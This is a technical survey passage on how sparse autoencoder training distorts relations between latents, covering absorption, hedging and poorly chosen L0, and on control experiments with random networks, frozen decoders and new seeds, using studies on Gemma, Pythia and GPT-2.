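Suppose a general feature p is present on 10 per cent of tokens and a specific feature c on 1 per cent, and c never appears without p. Both have strength 1, and their directions are perpendicular. A faithful dictionary has one latent for each feature, so both latents fire on every token with c. Under absorption, the latent for c also supplies the direction of p, and the latent for p does not fire on those tokens.

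| | Faithful | Halfway | Absorbed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direction of the specific latent | c | (c + p/2)/1.12 | (c + p)/√2 |
| Cosine with the general latent | 0 | 0.45 | 0.71 |
| Chance that the general latent fires with the specific one | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| General latent's activation on tokens with c | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Total activation on tokens with c | 2 | 1.62 | 1.41 |

All three dictionaries reconstruct the activations exactly, but absorption raises the cosine from 0 to 0.71, lowers the chance of joint firing from 1 to 0, and lowers phi from 0.30 to −0.03. A search for joint firing would find this pair only in the faithful and halfway dictionaries, while a search for similar directions would find it only in the halfway and absorbed ones.

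The total activation falls all the way from left to right, so an L1 penalty pulls training steadily towards absorption. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues proved this for a similar family of weights. A review, *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), points out that the proof assumes perpendicular features of fixed strength, no offsets and decoder vectors of any length, and doesn't show that the best possible dictionary absorbs. The assumption about length matters little, because the table uses decoder vectors of length one and the total still falls, though by 0.59 instead of 1.

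Absorption can also make specific latents resemble each other. Two latents with directions (p + c₁)/√2 and (p + c₂)/√2 have a cosine of 0.5 even if c₁ and c₂ are perpendicular, so a family of them would form a cluster on a map. *Tree SAE* (2026) averages each latent's highest cosine with any other latent and treats the result as a sign that latents combine concepts. Absorption also raises this average, so a high value does not show which of the two is responsible.

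Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues also produced absorption in a simulation with four perpendicular features and four latents. The SAE recovered all four features when they were independent, but showed absorption when one feature appeared only with another. Absorption was milder when the general feature's strength varied, because one latent can't represent the strengths of two features separately. The general latent then fired at 0.22 instead of 1 alongside the specific one, and stopped firing when the general feature's strength dropped to 0.75. Whether such a pair counts as co-active depends on the threshold for firing.

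### The first-letter experiments

To look for absorption in a language model, the researchers used a property that anyone can check, the first letter of a word. They gave Gemma 2 2B two examples of words with their first letters and asked for the first letter of a third word. They trained a linear probe for each letter of the alphabet on the model's activations at that third word, then looked for the SAE latent whose encoder vector was closest to each probe.

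None of the Gemma Scope SAEs matched the probes. In SAEs with a low L0, the letter latents were usually right when they fired but missed many words. In SAEs with a high L0, they missed fewer words but fired on more wrong ones.

Some of the misses came from ordinary splitting. One SAE had separate latents for words starting with "L" and with "l", and the two together worked much better than either alone. To account for splitting, the researchers added latents to a classifier one at a time and counted each new latent as part of a split if it raised F1 by more than 0.03.

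They then collected the words that the probe classified correctly but that activated none of these latents. For each word, they estimated how much each active latent contributed to the correct answer. They counted a case as absorption if one latent's effect exceeded the next largest by at least 1.0 and its cosine similarity with the probe was above 0.025. The absorption rate is the number of such cases divided by the number of words the probe classified correctly. It rose with both width and sparsity, and *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* reports highest average rates of about 0.35.

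The cosine criterion is weak. In Gemma's 2,304 dimensions, about one random direction in nine exceeds 0.025, so the test depends almost entirely on the other criterion. A latent for a particular word could have the largest effect on the answer for reasons unrelated to the letter direction. The researchers ruled this out for "short" by removing the letter component, but the rate does not include this check. The rate also misses cases in which several latents share the absorbed direction or the main latent still fires weakly, and they consider it an underestimate. The measure does not work beyond layer 17, because by then the model has moved the letter information to a later token.

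Absorption can add far less similarity than it does in the worked pair. The "short" latent has a cosine of 0.12 with the probe for S, and the main S latent's is about 0.6. If the two latents share nothing else, the cosine between them is about 0.07, which is lower than the typical nearest-neighbour cosine expected by chance in this dictionary. The value is small because the "short" latent represents much more than the first letter, so S makes up only a small part of its direction. Absorption stopped the two latents from firing together but made their directions only slightly more similar.

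### Dictionaries that are too narrow

Feature hedging occurs when the dictionary has no latent to spare for a feature. Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso studied it in SAEs with a single latent, on data with two perpendicular features of strength 1. In one of their cases, f₁ appears alone on 30 per cent of inputs and together with f₂ on another 10 per cent. If the latent's direction leans from f₁ towards f₂ by an angle θ, and the encoder matches the decoder, the mean squared error is

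0.3 sin²θ + 0.1(1 − sin 2θ)

A latent that represents only f₁ has an error of 0.10. The error is lowest, at about 0.07, when the latent leans 17 degrees from f₁ towards f₂. Leaning adds a small error when f₁ is alone, but it recovers part of f₂ when both are present. One latent is active in either case, so sparsity does not explain the mixing. In the researchers' experiments, an L1 penalty did not change the angle with the lowest error.

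The mixing has the same sign as the correlation between the features. When the features tended to exclude each other, the latent gained a negative component of f₂, even under a stronger L1 penalty. When the features were positively correlated but could also appear separately, a strong penalty did prevent mixing, because a positive component of f₂ makes the latent fire more often. With two latents, the SAE recovered the features correctly in both cases. A strict hierarchy between the features would instead lead to absorption.

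Hedging changes a latent's encoder and decoder in the same way, so it can increase both the similarity between latents and how often they fire together. If two otherwise perpendicular latents each have a cosine of 0.3 with a feature that has no latent, their cosine with each other is 0.09, or −0.09 if one of the two has a cosine of −0.3 instead. Absorption turns the general latent's encoder away from the specific feature but leaves its decoder direction unchanged.

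To look for hedging in language models, the researchers added 64 latents to a trained SAE, then continued training both it and a copy without the new latents. If the old latents had contained parts of the new latents' features, the extra training should remove those parts from the expanded SAE's old latents. The "hedging degree" measures how much the difference between the old latents in the two SAEs lies in the directions of the new latents, minus the amount for 64 random directions. On Gemma 2 2B, it was far higher in dictionaries with 4,096 latents or fewer than in wider ones, but it never reached zero, even with 65,536 latents.

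The fall with width is good evidence. The value that remains in wide dictionaries is less certain, because random directions are too easy a baseline. Training noise probably moves latents mostly along the directions in which activations vary, and new latents also lie along those directions. A fairer baseline would be 64 latents from an unrelated extension of the same SAE.

In one case, the researchers added one latent to an SAE with 8,192, and the new latent came to fire on links to style sheets in web pages. The old latent that lost most of the new latent's direction fired on "rel", an HTML attribute that such links use.

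Matryoshka SAEs reduce absorption because the first part of the dictionary has to reconstruct the input on its own, so it can't leave gaps for later latents to fill. But the first part is a narrow dictionary, which increases hedging. Hedging adds a positive component of each specific feature to the general latent's encoder, and absorption adds a negative one. In a simulation with three equally common specific features, reducing the weight of the first part's loss to 0.25 made the two effects cancel. When the specific features differed in frequency, no single weight cancelled the effects for all of them.

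### Too few or too many active latents

A dictionary can be wide enough and still mix features if too few latents are allowed to fire. In *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) simulated five features, each present on 40 per cent of inputs, so two were active on average. The first feature was correlated with the other four. A BatchTopK SAE with an L0 of 2 recovered all five. With an L0 of 1.8, training moved the SAE away from the correct solution even when it started there. The latents for the other four features gained a positive component of the first feature when the correlation was positive and a negative component when it was negative.

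A smaller example shows why. Suppose f₁ appears alone on 40 per cent of inputs and with f₂ on another 40 per cent, and only one latent may be active on each input. With separate latents for f₁ and f₂, the mean squared error is 0.4. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso show that tilting the first latent towards f₂ reduces the error to about 0.15. A latent for f₁ and another for f₁ + f₂ would reconstruct every input perfectly. This last arrangement is absorption, so a limit on the number of active latents can produce absorption through the reconstruction error alone.

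They also prove, for any number of features, that a small amount of mixing lowers the error when L0 is too low. The proof covers only SAEs without offsets, and in it the mixing that lowers the error is always positive, even between uncorrelated features. In their simulations, however, uncorrelated features did not mix, and negatively correlated ones mixed with a negative sign. The offset in the trained SAEs probably explains the difference. It can account for a feature's average, so mixing can lower the error only by using the correlation between features.

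In a larger simulation with 50 features, 11 were active on average. At an L0 of 5, every latent was a mixture of features. The trained SAE had a reconstruction error of 2.73, compared with 4.88 for the correct dictionary under the same limit, so ranking SAEs by reconstruction at equal sparsity would have favoured the wrong one. At an L0 of 18, some latents were mixtures but many were correct. An SAE whose L0 was lowered from 20 to 11 during training ended up correct, while one whose L0 was raised from 2 to 11 still had many wrong latents.

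Because mixing gives latents components in common, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso propose detecting it with the average size of the cosine over all pairs:

c_dec = average of |cos(dᵢ, dⱼ)| over all i < j

In the simulation, this was lowest at the true L0 of 11. The result also held for JumpReLU SAEs, and it roughly held when the 50 features shared 40 dimensions.

They then trained SAEs with about 32,800 latents on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B. The average cosine rose sharply when L0 fell below about 200. Sparse probing, which tests how well a few latents detect labelled concepts, worked best near that point. At higher L0, Llama's curve had a clear minimum, whereas the curve for layer 5 of Gemma was almost flat over a wide range. The researchers therefore trust the measure more for ruling out a very low L0 than for finding the best one. They conclude that most public SAEs, many with an L0 below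 100, are too sparse.

This assumes, as the simulations do, that the true features are perpendicular or overlap at random, so any additional similarity must come from the SAE. If related features lie close together in a model, as the works on text statistics suggest, the dictionary with the lowest average cosine may not be the correct one. The probing results provide independent support, but other tests favour a lower L0. In the first-letter experiments, single latents worked best at an L0 of about 25 to 50 in the first half of the model and 50 to 100 in the second half.

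If most SAEs are too sparse, this affects one of the main findings about the geometry of dictionaries. Li and colleagues found that latents which fire in the same texts tend to have similar directions, using an SAE with an L0 of 41 at layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso estimate that the right L0 for that layer is 200 to 250. An SAE that is too sparse mixes features that occur together, so training can make their latents similar even if the features are not. For example, if two perpendicular features each contribute a tenth as much to the other's latent as to their own, the latents have a cosine of about 0.2. Repeating the analysis on SAEs with an L0 of 40 and of 200 would show how much of the relation depends on sparsity.

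### What each type of SAE assumes

*Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur et al., 2025) argues that the rule that decides which latents fire also limits which concepts a dictionary can separate. ReLU and JumpReLU SAEs are suited to concepts that a flat boundary separates from everything else. TopK SAEs are suited to concepts that differ in angle and all need the same number of dimensions. An SAE may entirely miss a concept that it is not suited to.

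The reason lies in the encoder. A ReLU latent fires when its score, ⟨wᵢ, x⟩ + bᵢ, is positive, so it fires on one side of a flat boundary. A TopK SAE activates the k latents with the highest scores. Without bias terms, tripling x triples every score and leaves their order unchanged, so which latents fire depends only on the direction of x. Suppose two concepts lie in the same direction, one at strength 1 and the other at strength 3. A ReLU or JumpReLU latent with a threshold of 2 fires only on the stronger one, while a TopK SAE without bias terms activates the same latents for both.

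TopK assumes that every input needs the same number of latents, which can create joint firing. With k = 8, an input that needs only one latent can still activate seven others that represent nothing further, while an input that needs twenty is limited to eight. BatchTopK reduces this problem by letting the number of active latents vary between inputs.

All these types treat concepts as directions, so their reconstructions can grow without limit along any latent. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* contrasts them with methods that treat concepts as points and reconstruct each activation as a weighted average of a few landmarks. Because the weights in these methods always add up to 1, each latent's covariances with the others must add up to minus its own variance, so some latents will be negatively correlated whatever the model represents.

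### Deriving the effects from the objective

Several of these effects follow from a single condition, which Dorrell (2026), in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, derives for an ideal SAE with an L1 penalty. For each latent i, let

zᵢ = (fᵢ − mean of fᵢ) / mean of fᵢ

This is −1 whenever the latent is silent. In an optimal dictionary, −cos(dᵢ, dⱼ) must lie between the smallest and largest values that zᵢ takes while latent j is silent.

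If a "labrador" latent fires only when a "dog" latent does, its z is always −1 when "dog" doesn't fire. The condition then requires a cosine of exactly 1, so the two latents would have the same direction. An optimal dictionary therefore cannot contain a strict hierarchy of firing. It can split "dog" into separate breeds, or keep a "dog" latent that doesn't fire on labradors. Dorrell points out that the second option, absorption, is then also splitting, with one latent for "any other dog".

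A related condition applies to features that have no latent of their own. If the dictionary has a latent for "dog" but none for "labrador", the "dog" latent has to include part of the labrador direction, as in hedging.

Dorrell tested the pairwise condition on an SAE for GPT-2 small and found no violations among 14 million pairs on the kind of text used for training. Violations appeared on French and German Wikipedia and on code. One latent, for French loan words in English, fired so often on French text that it was active whenever a certain grammatical latent was. So the same two latents can form a hierarchy on one kind of text but not on another.

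Passing the test on 14 million pairs is weaker evidence than it seems, because a single token on which "labrador" fires strongly without "dog" can satisfy the condition, even if the two fire together everywhere else. The result rules out perfect hierarchies among the tested latents, but nearly perfect ones could still be common.

The theory also explains the opposed pairs that Sun and colleagues found among dense latents. When a quantity varies along one line and the L1 penalty is very small, the offset is at the median. If the quantity is at its lowest value more than half the time, that value is the median, and one latent covers everything above it. Otherwise the data lie on both sides of the offset, and the SAE needs two latents with opposite directions.

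In Dorrell's limit of unlimited width, splitting continues until one latent points from the offset towards each data point, apart from points that share a direction or lie very close to the offset. The final set of latents depends on the individual data points and the penalty, so more splitting is not in itself evidence of more features. Anthropic had conjectured that a dictionary of unlimited width would instead return an ideal set of specific features. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* proves a related result for a feature that fills a sphere in several dimensions. If a dictionary has one latent per dimension and the spare latents are duplicates, moving the duplicates to new directions lowers the L1 loss.

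A strong enough sparsity penalty has the opposite effect. *HiPACE* (2026) considers k specific features that are active together and share a parent direction, each with a distinct part of size α. Encoding all of them adds a sparsity penalty of λk to the loss, while using a single parent latent adds a penalty of λ and an error of α²k. The parent latent gives a lower loss when λ is greater than α²k/(k − 1). For k = 2 and α = 0.3, the threshold is 0.18, and above it the dictionary loses the distinctions between the specific features. *HiPACE* also calls this "absorption", although here the general latent replaces the specific ones.

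*C2R* (2026) attributes both splitting and absorption to the sparsity penalty being computed on each input separately. The loss doesn't require the S latent to fire on "short" just because it fires on "snake". The paper adds a loss term that compares latents across a batch, and reports less splitting and absorption with no loss of reconstruction quality.

The table brings these pressures together with the tiling and merging described earlier.

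| Pressure | Cosine | Joint firing | Dependence on width or L0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Splitting | High between the specific latents | Rare between them | Grows with width and with lower L0 |
| Absorption | Rises between general and specific latents, sometimes only slightly | Falls, to zero if complete | Grows with width and with lower L0 |
| Merging of features that occur together | Up to 0.71 between the merged latent and each of two parts | Disappears where the merged latent replaces its parts | Grows with width |
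| Tiling of a continuous variable | High between neighbouring tiles | None if one tile is enough; neighbours overlap under an L1 penalty | More tiles with width, unless the variable has few distinct values |
| Hedging | Rises if two latents mix in the same feature with the same sign, falls if the signs differ | Can rise, because the encoder mixes too | Strongest in narrow dictionaries |
| L0 too low | Rises between latents for features that occur together, becomes negative for features that exclude each other | Limited, because fewer latents may fire | Absent at the true L0 in simulations |
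| L0 too high | Rises, less in JumpReLU than in BatchTopK SAEs | Rises, because more latents fire than there are features present | Grows with L0 |
| Non-negative activations | −1 between the two sides of an axis | None between them | Depends on how often the variable is active |

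## Control experiments with random networks, fixed directions and repeated training

SAE training can produce almost every kind of relation between latents by itself. To find out which relations it does produce, researchers can repeat an analysis with one possible source removed and see which relations remain. They do this in three main ways.

| Control | What it removes | What stays the same | What a surviving relation shows |
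|---|---|---|---|
| Random network | Everything the model learned | The text, the architecture and the SAE's training | The model did not have to learn it |
| Fixed decoder directions | What the SAE learned about directions | The trained model, the text and a trainable encoder | It doesn't depend on learned directions |
| New seed | One particular set of random starting weights | Everything else | It was not an accident of those weights |

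Suppose the invented shop dictionary were trained on a network with random weights, including a random vector for each token. Latents for "Monday" and "Tuesday" would still fire in the same lists, because the text hasn't changed. But the latents for the days should no longer lie in calendar order around a circle. Seven days can be arranged around a circle in 360 different orders, counting rotations and mirror images as the same, so the right order would rarely appear by chance.

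If the latents' directions are fixed at random, the days cannot form a ring even if they do in the model, but their latents can still fire together. Retraining a normal autoencoder with a new seed should preserve both the ring and the co-activation. The "Sunday in opening hours" latent would probably reappear too, because the sparsity penalty favours that combination in every run. A relation that persists across seeds is therefore only weak evidence that it comes from the model.

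### Networks that have learned nothing

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, tested whether the usual quality scores can tell a trained model from a random one. They used Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and compared five versions of each:

- the trained model
- the model's original weights before any training
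- a model with all weights redrawn at random, with the same mean and variance as the trained weights
- the same, but with the trained token embeddings kept
- a trained model that received a new random vector every time a token appeared, as a noise control.

For each version, they trained TopK SAEs with 32 active latents and 64 latents per dimension of the model. A language model then explained 100 latents from each SAE and used the explanations to judge whether each latent fires on highlighted tokens. The score is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect judgement.

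In the largest model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped, while the noise control stayed near 0.5. The gap between the two versions was wider in the smallest models. Dictionary width may be one reason. The SAEs for the largest model have about 262,000 latents for a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, so even a random network's SAE could have a separate latent for each token. Such latents are easy to explain. The SAEs for the smallest model have only 32,768 latents.

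The latents did differ between trained and random networks. In trained models, latents in later layers fired on a wider variety of tokens, while in random networks they mostly fired on one or a few tokens at every depth. If this holds, a co-activation graph for a random network should look much like a graph of which words appear together. That would make it a good baseline for maps such as the one Winnicki and colleagues built from a biology textbook.

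Heap and colleagues suggest two reasons why SAEs work on random networks. The first is that random layers preserve sparse structure in their input. If x = Dz + noise, where z is sparse and the columns of D are feature directions, then multiplying by a weight matrix W gives

Wx = (WD)z + W · noise

This is still a sparse sum, with new directions WD. The second possible reason is that random layers may create sparse structure themselves. In a toy experiment, a random two-layer network made even Gaussian noise easier to encode sparsely. Heap and colleagues leave open which reason matters more.

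A large random matrix roughly preserves the angles between vectors. With 2,304 output dimensions, it typically changes a cosine by about 0.02 or less. Real layers also contain attention and nonlinear steps, but a random network could still pass on neighbourhoods already present in its token embeddings. The random network with trained embeddings is therefore a control for what the later layers learned, and a ring of weekdays could survive in it.

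Gerasimov and colleagues later found a measure that does separate trained from random networks. They trained SAEs with different seeds on a trained GPT-2 and on a randomly initialized one, then counted the latents that reappeared in almost every run. The trained model had many such latents across a wide range of matching thresholds, while in the random model their share collapsed. Explanations of the random model's latents could still score highly, so good labels on a map of latents are not evidence that the model learned what the map shows.

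### Directions that training cannot change

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the trained language model and restricted the SAE instead. They compared fully trained SAEs with three baselines:

- **Frozen decoder.** The decoder directions stay at their random starting values, and the encoder learns when to use them.
- **Soft-frozen decoder.** Each direction may move, but its cosine with its random start must stay at 0.8 or above.
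- **Frozen encoder.** The encoder vectors stay random, and only the thresholds and the decoder learn.

The table gives average scores over three seeds for BatchTopK SAEs with 73,728 latents and an L0 of 160, at layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. Probing means sparse probing. Causal editing measures whether swapping latent activations can change one fact, such as which country Paris is in, without changing others.

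| SAE | Explained variance | Probing, one latent | Probing, five latents | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.64 |

Explanations of latents scored 0.88 with the soft-frozen decoder and 0.90 with full training. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that their baselines match trained SAEs and that current measures cannot be used to show that an SAE has found meaningful features.

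The abstract's claim that the baselines "match" the trained SAE is too strong. It compares the trained SAE with whichever baseline did best on each measure, which was the frozen decoder for probing and the soft-frozen decoder for editing. No single baseline came close on every measure. Across three model layers, trained SAEs were significantly better in all 30 comparisons of explained variance, 21 of 30 for probing with one latent and 20 of 30 for editing. With only three seeds, the comparisons that showed no significant advantage are weak evidence that the baselines perform equally well.

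The editing score also varies very little in some settings. On Llama 3 8B, one frozen SAE explained none of the variance and did no better than chance at probing, but it still scored 0.485 on editing, compared with 0.527 for the fully trained SAE. Similar editing scores on that model are therefore weak evidence about the quality of either dictionary.

The soft-frozen decoder can still contain learned neighbourhoods, so it is not a fully random baseline. A cosine of 0.8 lets each latent turn 37 degrees from its initial direction, so two latents that start at right angles can end up with a cosine of 0.96. A large group can also form a cluster if every latent in it adds the same new component. Each pair then reaches a cosine of 0.36, whereas a latent's nearest neighbour among 73,728 random directions would have a cosine of only about 0.09.

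Korznikov and colleagues calculate that an arbitrary feature has practically no chance of lying within a cosine of 0.8 of any latent's initial direction. That rules out a close match, but the latent that starts nearest to the feature could still turn far enough to reach a cosine of about 0.67 with it. They also tried a limit of 0.95, which lets each latent turn only 18 degrees from its initial direction. The editing score fell to 0.68 and the score for probing with one latent fell to 0.64. This is better evidence that these two scores depend little on precise directions.

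The fully frozen decoder is the informative control for neighbourhoods. Its encoder can still learn when each latent should fire, so a latent can have a sensible label even though its direction is random. A map of such a dictionary would show well-labelled points with meaningless neighbours. Accurate labels for individual latents therefore do not show that a map's neighbourhoods are meaningful. These experiments do not test whether neighbourhoods in trained dictionaries are meaningful, because none of the scores depends on which latents are close to each other.

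The paper's better version of the frozen decoder draws random directions with the same covariance as the model's activations, so it is close to the fair baseline for cosines described earlier. Zhang and Wang compared decoder cosines with explanations. Repeating their comparison on this frozen dictionary would show how much of the link between cosines and explanations depends on learned directions.

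Korznikov and colleagues also used artificial data with 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions. They counted a feature as found if a latent had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with it. When all features were equally common, a BatchTopK SAE explained 67 per cent of the variance but found only 3 features, while a TopK SAE found 99.9 per cent of them. When the frequencies varied as widely as in real dictionaries, TopK found 43 per cent and the other three types of SAE found 7 to 9 per cent. If an SAE misses most of the true directions, the angles between its latents may not resemble the angles between the features, even if it reconstructs its input well.

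### How many latents return with a new seed

*Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2024) reported that training was robust across two seeds. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025), Paulo and Belrose found much less agreement. They trained two TopK SAEs with 32,768 latents on one layer of Pythia 160M, using the same data in the same order. They paired the latents of the two SAEs one to one to maximise the average cosine similarity, once for the encoders and once for the decoders. They counted a latent as shared if both pairings gave it the same partner with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7.

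Only 42 per cent of latents were shared between repeated training runs, and 30 per cent for an SAE with about 131,000 latents on Llama 3 8B. The share fell when the SAE had more latents or allowed more of them to be active at once, and rose with longer training.

With nine seeds for Pythia, about 35 per cent of the latents in a typical SAE appeared in none of the other eight. If every latent had the same 42 per cent chance of reappearing in each of the other runs, only about 1 per cent would be missing from all eight. The chance of reappearing must therefore vary widely between latents, from almost never to almost always.

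Gerasimov and colleagues confirmed this with 96 TopK SAEs for GPT-2, each with 16,384 latents. To match latents between runs, they required only similar decoder directions, again with a cosine of at least 0.7. About 52 per cent of latents reappeared in at least 95 per cent of the other runs, and about 10 per cent reappeared in at most 5 per cent of them. The unstable latents fired less often than the stable ones, and switching them off damaged the reconstruction much less, even when the researchers switched off four times as many. Explanations of unstable latents often mentioned fragments of words, whereas those of stable latents more often mentioned phrases.

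Paulo and Belrose found that many unstable latents have good explanations, including one for abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. A single dictionary can therefore lack interpretable latents that another run would have produced, and a gap on a map of its latents may be due to the random seed.

Korznikov and colleagues observed that an SAE had reached most of its final accuracy after 5 per cent of training, while most directions were still near their random starts. They suggest that SAEs may work largely by combining almost random directions. Latents that recur across seeds limit how far this can explain the frozen baselines. If two SAEs for GPT-2 each moved a latent towards the same feature without leaving the 0.8 limit, the two latents would typically have a cosine of at most about 0.5 with each other. Latents that match at 0.7 across seeds must therefore usually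 have moved beyond that limit.

### Making dictionaries agree

The type of SAE strongly affects how many latents reappear when it is retrained. Gerasimov and colleagues compared several types on the same layer of GPT-2, including Hierarchical TopK, in which one dictionary has to work at several levels of sparsity.

| SAE type | L0 | Explained variance | Return in at least 95% of runs | Return in at most 5% of runs |
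|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with an L1 penalty | 62 | 0.83 | 81% | 0.3% |
| Hierarchical TopK | 64 | 0.88 | 72% | 2.8% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 0.88 | 62% | 3.4% |
| TopK | 64 | 0.89 | 52% | 9.8% |
| TopK | 32 | 0.86 | 62% | 5.3% |

Relations between latents can be stable across training runs and still be wrong, because training can produce the same error every time. Lowering the L0 of a TopK SAE from 64 to 32 made its latents more consistent between runs, but Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found that too low an L0 makes an SAE mix features that occur together.

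Other methods tie the decoder directions to examples from the training data, put the latents in a fixed order of importance, or train on text that the model wrote. Gerasimov and colleagues combined several runs. They pooled the latents, discarded any with a cosine similarity of 0.7 or more to one already in the pool, kept the 16,384 that recurred most often, and briefly trained an SAE built from them. This SAE was more consistent than an ordinary one and reconstructed almost as well.

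This construction is poorly suited to studying neighbourhoods, because the 0.7 rule removes close neighbours within a run as well as duplicates between runs. For example, if eight latents are evenly spaced around a circle, adjacent ones have a cosine similarity of 0.71, so the rule would discard at least some of them.

### Relations that outlast their latents

Repeated training can recover the same relation between latents without recovering the same latents. Gerasimov and colleagues showed this with artificial data in 32 dimensions, where 80 features pointed in general directions and 20 shared a single plane. The SAEs found the 80 in almost every run. Individual latents for the other 20 returned in only about a quarter of runs, but each run's latents for these features together spanned a similar plane. The same would happen if different runs tiled a manifold in different but equivalent ways.

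In GPT-2, the main directions of the unstable latents in one run also accounted well for the unstable latents in other runs. This is weaker evidence of shared structure, because the unstable latents spread over the equivalent of 450 to 500 of the model's 768 dimensions. Latents in every run may align with directions in which activations vary strongly, whether or not they represent the same features. A comparison with random directions that have the same covariance as the activations would test this explanation.

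Lan, Torr and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, compared relations between latents across pairs of models, including Pythia 70M and 160M, and Gemma 2 2B and 9B. They ran the same text through both models and paired each latent with the one in the other dictionary whose activations correlated most with its own. They then compared the decoder directions using two measures that don't change when a whole dictionary is rotated.

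One measure, representational similarity analysis, lists the distance between every pair of latents in each dictionary and calculates the rank correlation between the two lists. For directions of length one, the distance is √(2 − 2 cos), so the measure tests whether pairs of latents with a high cosine in one model also have a high cosine in the other. The second measure looks for linear combinations of the main directions that correlate across the two dictionaries.

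Lan and colleagues report high similarity between middle layers, and within groups of latents for subjects such as emotions. They used two baselines for these groups. The first pairs the same latents at random, to test whether the correspondence between individual latents matters. The second compares random sets of latents of the same size, to test whether any two sets would score as well.

These baselines, like the shuffled labels that Li and colleagues used, cannot rule out that SAE training itself links a latent's firing to its direction. If it does, two dictionaries whose latents were paired by firing would agree even if neither model had learned anything. Lan and colleagues address this problem more directly by also comparing SAEs for Pythia 70M with SAEs for a randomized version of the model.

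The high scores also apply only to selected latents. The researchers removed pairs that fired mainly on punctuation, spaces or special tokens, and kept only pairs whose five strongest tokens shared a word. They note that the first filter raised the scores significantly.

### Testing the relations themselves

Some groups of latents have reappeared after one change to the dictionary. Clarke and colleagues found their "some of" group again at a lower L0, and Gurnee and colleagues found character-count latents at three widths. *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* includes a random network, and Suvorikova and colleagues compared training runs with different seeds. But none of these studies tests the same neighbourhoods, co-activation groups and rings across new seeds, new widths and a random network.

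Such an experiment could train SAEs with ten seeds at each of two widths, on a trained model and on the same model with random weights. It could also train ten SAEs per width with frozen decoders. The public Gemma Scope SAEs are unsuitable for the seed comparison because they all started from the same seed, according to what DeepMind's interpretability team told Paulo and Belrose.

The latents should be matched by when they fire, since matching by cosine would select those that kept their direction. A latent may need several counterparts, particularly at a different width. One could then run three tests:

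- **Neighbourhoods.** Take a latent's ten nearest neighbours and count how many of their counterparts are among the ten nearest in the other dictionary. With 16,384 latents, about 0.06 per cent would be there by chance.
- **Co-activation groups.** Cluster the latents of each dictionary by joint firing and compare the groupings, using the random network to estimate how much agreement comes from the text alone.
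- **Rings.** Reconstruct the weekdays from each dictionary's relevant latents and check their order, without requiring the same latents to return.

If the latents for medical and legal immunity were neighbours in nearly every dictionary for the trained model but in none for the random one, their closeness would most likely come from what the model learned. If they were equally close in both, the text or the SAE's training would be enough to explain it. A neighbourhood that appeared at only one dictionary width would suggest splitting or hedging.

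This design needs a moderate amount of compute. Korznikov and colleagues used one GPU for about 12 hours per SAE, so the 60 SAEs here would take roughly 720 GPU hours if they were the same size.
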